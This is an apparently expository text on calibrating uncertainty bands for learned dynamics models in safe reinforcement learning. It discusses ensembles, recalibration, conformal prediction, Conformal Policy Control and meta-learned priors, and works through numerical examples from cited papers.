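### The mean and spread of an ensemble

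A single network's prediction does not indicate how wrong it might be. The usual remedy is an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained on the same data. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2022) uses an ensemble in which each network outputs a mean and a variance for every coordinate of the next state. Training adjusts each network to make the observed next states as likely as possible. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and in the random batches of data at each training step.

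Most ensemble methods use the average of the networks' means as μ and the standard deviation of those means as σ, while the networks' variances describe the noise. Some ensembles use simpler networks that output only a mean, but Curi and colleagues point out that these do not represent aleatoric uncertainty correctly.

Suppose a drone has only flown at up to 2 metres per second, where its air drag is proportional to speed. Five networks predict that its drag at 6 metres per second will be 2.9, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.1 newtons. The mean is 3.0 and the spread is 0.1. If drag grows faster at high speed and the true value is 5 newtons, the error is 20 times the spread, so the band contains the true value only if β is at least 20.

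Training an ensemble of neural networks compares their predictions with observed next states, so it constrains the networks only at states in the data. Elsewhere, their disagreement depends on the random starting weights and batches. It is often larger where data are scarce, which makes ensembles useful, but similar networks can also extrapolate in the same wrong way, and nothing in the training prevents this. With a GP, the kernel values fall to zero far from the data and the variance formula returns σ to its prior value, but an ensemble has no equivalent formula.

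### Can a network satisfy the assumption?

Curi and colleagues hold that recalibration can make networks satisfy the calibration assumption. Luo and Ma say that how to obtain a provably well-calibrated model is a challenging open question, especially under *domain shift*, when the model must make predictions for states unlike those in its training data.

Optimism about calibrating neural networks is still common. In 2023, Sukhija and colleagues wrote that calibration methods for Bayesian neural networks perform very well in practice. *SOMBRL*, a 2025 paper by Sukhija and colleagues, proves its regret bounds for GPs and adds that they extend to other well-calibrated models, such as Bayesian neural networks. The bounds do extend to a network if it is well-calibrated, but this does not establish which networks are.

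A wrong band reduces the reward these algorithms get, because they have no safety constraint. Luo and Ma wanted to avoid every safety violation during training, so they had more reason to be careful. Their algorithm, CRABS, learns a *barrier certificate*, a function h that is negative at every unsafe state. Wherever h is at least 0, it must also be at least 0 at every next state in the model's confidence region. So a system that starts where h is at least 0 never becomes unsafe, by the same kind of induction used with a Lyapunov function.

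CRABS uses the set of means that the networks predict as its confidence region. This set contains the true next state only if one of the networks is exactly right, and Luo and Ma call it a coarse approximation. CRABS still had no safety violations in four runs on each of four tasks with a pendulum or a cart and pole. All four algorithms they compared it with, including constrained policy optimisation, had many.

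These results are only weak evidence that the ensemble was calibrated. When Luo and Ma replaced the learned certificate with a handcrafted one, the algorithm had many violations, so the model alone did not keep the system safe. The tasks also had at most four state coordinates, and Luo and Ma found it harder in higher dimensions to learn a model that was accurate and calibrated, even on the kind of data it was trained on.

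### Recalibration step by step

The method that Curi and colleagues cite comes from *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018). Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made it part of the learning loop:

1. Run the agent and add the new transitions to the data.
2. Split the data into a training set and a calibration set.
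3. Fit the model to the training set. For each state and action, it predicts a probability distribution over the next state.
4. For each transition in the calibration set, compute the probability that the model gave to outcomes at or below the observed one.
5. For each stated probability p, count how often the value from step 4 is at most p. Fit a function R that converts stated probabilities into these observed frequencies.
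6. Replace every stated probability p with R(p), plan with the corrected model, and return to step 1.

Suppose a model predicts a next position of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the standard deviation of its errors is actually 0.2. Its 90% interval, from 2.34 to 2.66, then contains only 59% of the outcomes. In the calibration set, 5% of the outcomes fall below the model's 0.05th percentile, and another 5% fall above its 99.95th. Without retraining the network, recalibration therefore doubles the width of the 90% interval, which now runs between these two percentiles, from 2.17 to 2.83.

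Malik and colleagues first tested the method on problems where an algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options, using a linear model of the reward. Recalibration made no difference on artificial data that were linear. It increased the total reward on two real datasets where the linear model was wrong, from 208 to 604 on census data and from 558 to 678 on forest cover data, out of a possible 1,200 in each.

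The second task was to order perishable goods for a supermarket. Malik and colleagues trained a network on the sales of 100 popular items from a chain in Ecuador and tested it on three later months. The aim was to minimise the sum of spoiled goods and unmet demand:

| | Recalibrated model | Original model | Always stock 1.5 times expected demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units spoiled | 7,466 | 3,148 | 13,699 |
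| Units of unmet demand | 9,327 | 17,358 | 11,817 |
| Total loss | 16,793 | 20,506 | 25,516 |

Recalibration reduced the total loss by 18% (the paper's text gives 14%, which doesn't match its figures), but it more than doubled the amount of spoiled goods. If the store had strictly limited spoilage, the recalibrated model might have exceeded the limit where the original did not.

They also recalibrated ensembles on three simulated control tasks. On HalfCheetah, in which a two-legged robot learns to run, the recalibrated version came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 time steps, half as many as the previous leading method needed.

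These gains are plausible because the algorithms maximise expected reward. Malik and colleagues prove, for systems with discrete states, that a calibrated model gives the correct expected reward of a policy. Since expected reward is an average, calibration that holds on average can be enough to estimate it correctly.

### What recalibration leaves out

Malik and colleagues ran no safety experiments, although they note that an agent with miscalibrated intervals is more likely to enter a failure state. Recalibration can lower that risk on average, but it is not enough for a safety proof.

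The method uses the same function R at every input. Suppose 90% of a car's calibration data come from dry roads, where the model's stated standard deviation is right. The other 10% come from wet roads, where the errors are five times as large as stated. The original 90% intervals contain 84% of all outcomes. Recalibration widens them from 1.64 to 2.1 standard deviations either side of the mean, which raises the overall figure to 90%. But the widened intervals contain 96% of outcomes on dry roads and only 33% on wet roads.

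The overall coverage of 90% also holds only for this mix of roads. If the next policy finds a shortcut that is always wet, coverage drops to 33%. The loop would correct the intervals once the new policy had produced data, but the car would already have driven the shortcut with the wrong intervals. Sukhija and colleagues (2023) made the related observation that models that learn from reward-seeking policies fail to generalise to other states and actions.

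Recalibration also corrects the intervals for noisy outcomes, not the band for the function itself. In the earlier example, where noise with a standard deviation of 1 hid a constant error of 0.1 in the model's mean, recalibration would change almost nothing. That error does little harm over a single step, where the noise dominates, but it adds up over many steps while the noise partly cancels. If deviations neither grow nor shrink by themselves, over 400 steps the noise typically adds a deviation of about 20 and the constant error adds 40.

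Finally, a joint guarantee requires very small failure probabilities at individual inputs, such as the 0.05% in the earlier example with 100 inputs. Of 1,000 calibration outcomes, an average of only 0.5 would fall outside such an interval, which is far too few to estimate where the interval should end.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* also uses held-out data to set the width of an interval, but it comes with a guarantee for a finite amount of data and works for any model. In the version that Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, describe, an engineer computes the model's absolute error on N held-out outcomes and sorts the errors. For an interval with coverage 1 − α, the half-width is the error with rank

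⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and α = 10%, this is the 90th smallest. If it equals 0.12, the interval for the next outcome is the prediction plus or minus 0.12.

The proof needs no knowledge of the model or the noise. The new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 errors, including itself. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the interval contains the outcome. An engineer can also divide each error by the model's σ before sorting, which gives a value for β.

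The 90% is an average over possible inputs and calibration sets, so the intervals can still fail on wet roads, as with recalibration. Even the overall coverage depends on which 99 outcomes the engineer held out, and typically varies by about three percentage points. Small failure probabilities still require a lot of data; at 0.05%, the formula gives a finite interval only with at least 1,999 held-out outcomes.

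Conformal prediction can cover all the time steps of a trajectory together. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) take the largest error over each held-out trajectory and sort these maxima. They use the sorted values to set the width of a tube around the predicted path, so that the tube contains an entire new trajectory with the stated probability.

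The ranking argument works only if the data are *exchangeable*, which means that shuffling the old and new outcomes would not change their joint distribution. This holds for independent draws from a single distribution, but generally not for data from an old policy combined with an outcome under a new one. In an example from Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, the way pedestrians cross in front of a slow car is poor evidence of what they will do when the car accelerates.

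### When a new policy changes the data

One response is to adjust the intervals while the system runs. Zhou and colleagues use *adaptive* conformal prediction, which changes the working failure probability α_k after every step:

α_{k+1} = α_k + s · (α − e_k)

Here α is the target miss rate, s is a step size, and e_k is 1 if the last interval missed the outcome and 0 otherwise. With α = 10% and s = 0.05, a miss lowers α_k by 4.5 percentage points, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.5 points, so nine hits offset one miss. As long as α_k stays within fixed limits, about one interval in ten misses in the long run, no matter how the data change.

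Zhou and colleagues use the resulting error bound in a safety constraint. For instance, a robot one metre from a wall might have to keep at least 80% of that distance in the next step. If the model predicts a distance of 0.9 metres, the predicted margin is 0.1 metres. The controller allows the action only if the error bound for such margins is at most 0.1 metres.

Their theorem is that the constraint then holds with probability 1 − α. But the proof relies on the guarantee from ordinary conformal prediction, which requires exchangeable data. The update rule controls only the long-run frequency of misses, so several can occur in a row after the policy changes. The intervals widen only after a miss, which may already have caused a collision.

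Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead widen the tube before the new policy runs. They consider a vehicle that plans a sequence of actions among other agents, such as pedestrians, who react to it. In each episode, they run the current plan many times and use conformal prediction to find a radius q for the tube around another agent's predicted path. They then add the most that the agent's path could change because of the new plan:

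new radius = q + (sensitivity) × (largest change in any action)

The sensitivity comes from the Lipschitz constants of the vehicle and the other agents. The new plan also depends on the new radius, so the equation is circular. It can be solved by assuming a second Lipschitz constant for how quickly the plan changes with the radius. The product of this constant and the sensitivity is κ. If κ is below 1 and q is smaller than the old radius r, the new radius is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). In a simulation with drones, κ was 0.6 and the first radius was 8 metres. The first data gave q = 1.31, so the next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres.

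With the settings in Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' experiments, the theorem guarantees that at least 90% of the new plan's trajectories are safe. The guarantee holds with 95% confidence for each update, because the calibration data might be unrepresentative. It requires valid Lipschitz constants, an initial radius known to be safe, and a feasible plan for the new radius. The sensitivity can also be very large. For example, if a change of 1 in the car's actions can shift a pedestrian by 1 in every step, and existing shifts can grow by 10% per step, the total shift could exceed 1,000 after 50 steps. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest that the constants can also be estimated from data, but then the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimates.

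In a simulation of a car and a pedestrian, the corrected tubes kept coverage at the 90% target. Two methods that calibrated only once used too small a radius, 0.54 instead of about 0.78, and their coverage fell to nearly zero. A third method recalibrated in every episode without the correction. Its coverage also fell to nearly zero at first, but recovered once the radius settled. Losing coverage did not necessarily mean a collision, because the simulated pedestrian moves away from the car.

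In the drone simulation, the uncorrected methods did not collapse, and no method had a collision. The other drones had learned their policies among agents that avoid collisions, so their behaviour hardly changed with the new plans. How much a policy change damages calibration therefore depends on how strongly the environment reacts.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) address a related problem in *Conformal Policy Control*. If an engineer estimates the risk of several policies from the same data and picks the most ambitious one that looks safe, the choice favours policies whose risk the data happen to understate. They warn that, for the same reason, using conformal prediction sets to select a policy voids the sets' coverage guarantee.

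The method starts with a policy that is known to be safe and limits how much more often a new policy may take any action. Suppose the safe policy takes an aggressive action 1% of the time and the new policy would take it 40% of the time. With a limit of 5 times the safe policy's rate, the method cuts the action's weight from 40% to 5%. The other action keeps its weight of 60%, and after the weights are rescaled to sum to 100%, the new policy takes the aggressive action 7.7% of the time.

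The algorithm estimates the risk of this mixture from the safe policy's record. Suppose the safe policy made 1,000 decisions. Of the 10 aggressive ones, 1 caused a violation, and of the other 990, 5 did. The algorithm counts each aggressive decision 7.7 times because the mixture takes such decisions 7.7 times as often as the safe policy. As a precaution, it also adds one imaginary violation with the largest weight. The estimated risk is 2.0% for the mixture and 8.0% for the unrestricted new policy, so with a tolerance of 5%, only the mixture passes. The algorithm tries limits in ascending order until one fails, then keeps the limit before it.

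Prinster and colleagues prove that the average loss of the selected policy is at most the tolerance plus a term that measures how much the chosen limit depends on any single observation. The proof requires exact weights, which take too much computation, so the experiments use approximations. The safe policy must also take the aggressive action occasionally to provide data about it. The distribution of situations in which the policy acts must stay the same. That assumption is reasonable for a system that answers unrelated medical questions, but not for a robot, whose actions determine which states it reaches next.

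In one experiment, the method selected training data for a GP, including data from a robot arm, and kept constraint violations at the chosen level of 20%. In another, it designed sequences for tasks that imitate problems from molecular biology. Without the method, more than 80% of the designs became infeasible. The method gave the best results when it allowed a risk somewhat above 60%. Such tolerances are better suited to laboratory work, where a failure wastes one experiment, than to a robot that must not crash.

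### What a clean test record means

Suppose an engineer tests a band on 3,000 independent inputs and finds no misses. If the true miss rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)^3000, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. The engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 0.1%. But this bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs, and a planner draws its inputs differently.

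For example, suppose the band misses the function at 0.05% of inputs. There is a 22% chance that 3,000 tests find none of these misses. In the supermarket experiment of Malik and colleagues, the planner compared 5,000 random plans before every decision. Suppose another planner does the same, each of its plans relies on one input drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs, and a miss makes a plan look better than all the plans without one. In about 92% of decisions, at least one of the 5,000 plans then relies on a miss, and the planner picks such a plan.

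Real planners rarely do this badly, because many misses are too small to matter or make a plan look worse than it is. The example shows how much the miss rate on test data can differ from the miss rate on the inputs the planner selects. Testing on those inputs would solve the problem, but on a real machine this means running the new policy before anyone knows whether it is safe. The policy also has to stay fixed, since the next update changes the inputs again.

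Tests are better at refuting calibration than at confirming it. In a system without noise, a single outcome outside the band proves that the band is wrong. Noise makes this harder, because an outcome can fall outside the band even if the true function lies inside it. To detect that a mean is off by 0.1 when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, an engineer would need around 900 measurements at the same input, but a robot rarely returns to exactly the same state.

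Passed tests alone cannot establish calibration everywhere, however many there are, because the function could take any value between the tested inputs. A smoothness assumption limits how much the error can change between tests. Suppose there is no noise, the error f − μ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and every tested error is at most 0.02. If every input lies within 0.03 of a tested one, the error is at most 0.05 everywhere. With one input that ranges from 0 to 1, this takes 17 tests, and with two such inputs, a grid of 576 is enough. The 16 inputs of a quadrotor model would require far too many tests, as with the Lipschitz band in the previous section. A neural network may also have a large Lipschitz constant, which makes the error less smooth than the true dynamics.

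### Priors learned from other systems

*Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* (Lew, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) uses a neural network and still proves that its band is valid at all times. The method suits a robot that faces many versions of the same problem, such as carrying payloads of different masses. It uses data from earlier versions, or from a simulator, to learn a prior for the next version. This is a form of *meta-learning*, in which a model learns from many tasks how to adapt quickly to a new one.

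Before deployment, the network learns features φ(x, u) of the state and action. The model of the unknown part of the dynamics is a weighted sum of these features, θᵀφ(x, u), with a separate weight vector θ for each state coordinate. Training also produces a Gaussian prior for the weights. During operation, the features stay fixed and the robot updates only the weights, using the standard formulas for Bayesian linear regression. The resulting model is a GP whose kernel is learned from data on similar systems.

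The proof rests on two assumptions about this training:

- For every system the robot might meet, some weight vector reproduces the unknown dynamics exactly, at all states and actions.
- For a new system, these weights lie inside a stated region of the prior with high probability.

With noise that is sub-Gaussian, the band then contains the true dynamics at all inputs and all times with probability at least 1 − δ. Measured in the model's standard deviations, its half-width is

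√( ln(det Λ_t / det Λ_0) + 2 ln(1/δ') ) + √( ρ_t · q )

Here Λ_0 and Λ_t are the precision matrices of the weights (their inverse covariances, up to the noise variance) at the start and at time t, and δ' is δ divided by twice the number of state coordinates. The number q sets the size of the prior region, and ρ_t is the largest eigenvalue of Λ_0 divided by the smallest eigenvalue of Λ_t. The first square root has the same form as the noise part of Abbasi-Yadkori's formula. The second replaces the norm bound B, so data from similar systems supply a quantity that engineers would otherwise have to guess.

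With ten features, two state coordinates and δ = 2%, q is 25.2. If the prior treats all features alike, the band initially extends 3.3 + 5.0 = 8.3 standard deviations on either side of the mean. Lew and colleagues report that their values are small enough to use, whereas researchers usually have to reduce the values for ordinary GPs by hand. They also train the features in a way that keeps the second term small. They tested the approach in simulation and on a free-floating robot that imitates a spacecraft.

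The two assumptions resemble those for GPs. If no combination of the learned features matches the true dynamics, the band can fail to contain them, as can happen when a GP has the wrong kernel. Lew and colleagues say that the first assumption can be relaxed to allow a small approximation error if the band is widened. The probability in the second assumption refers to systems drawn from the same population as the training data, so the guarantee does not cover an unfamiliar kind of payload, such as a half-full tank of liquid.

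Lew and colleagues consider both assumptions realistic and say engineers can check them on held-out data before deployment. But the first assumption concerns every state and action, so tests can only refute it. The second is easier to test because it concerns a population of systems, but each system counts as a single test. In the example above, the prior may exclude the true weights of each coordinate with a probability of 0.5%. To confirm this with 95% confidence, an engineer would need to test about 600 held-out systems with no misses, which is feasible in a simulator but hardly feasible with real payloads.
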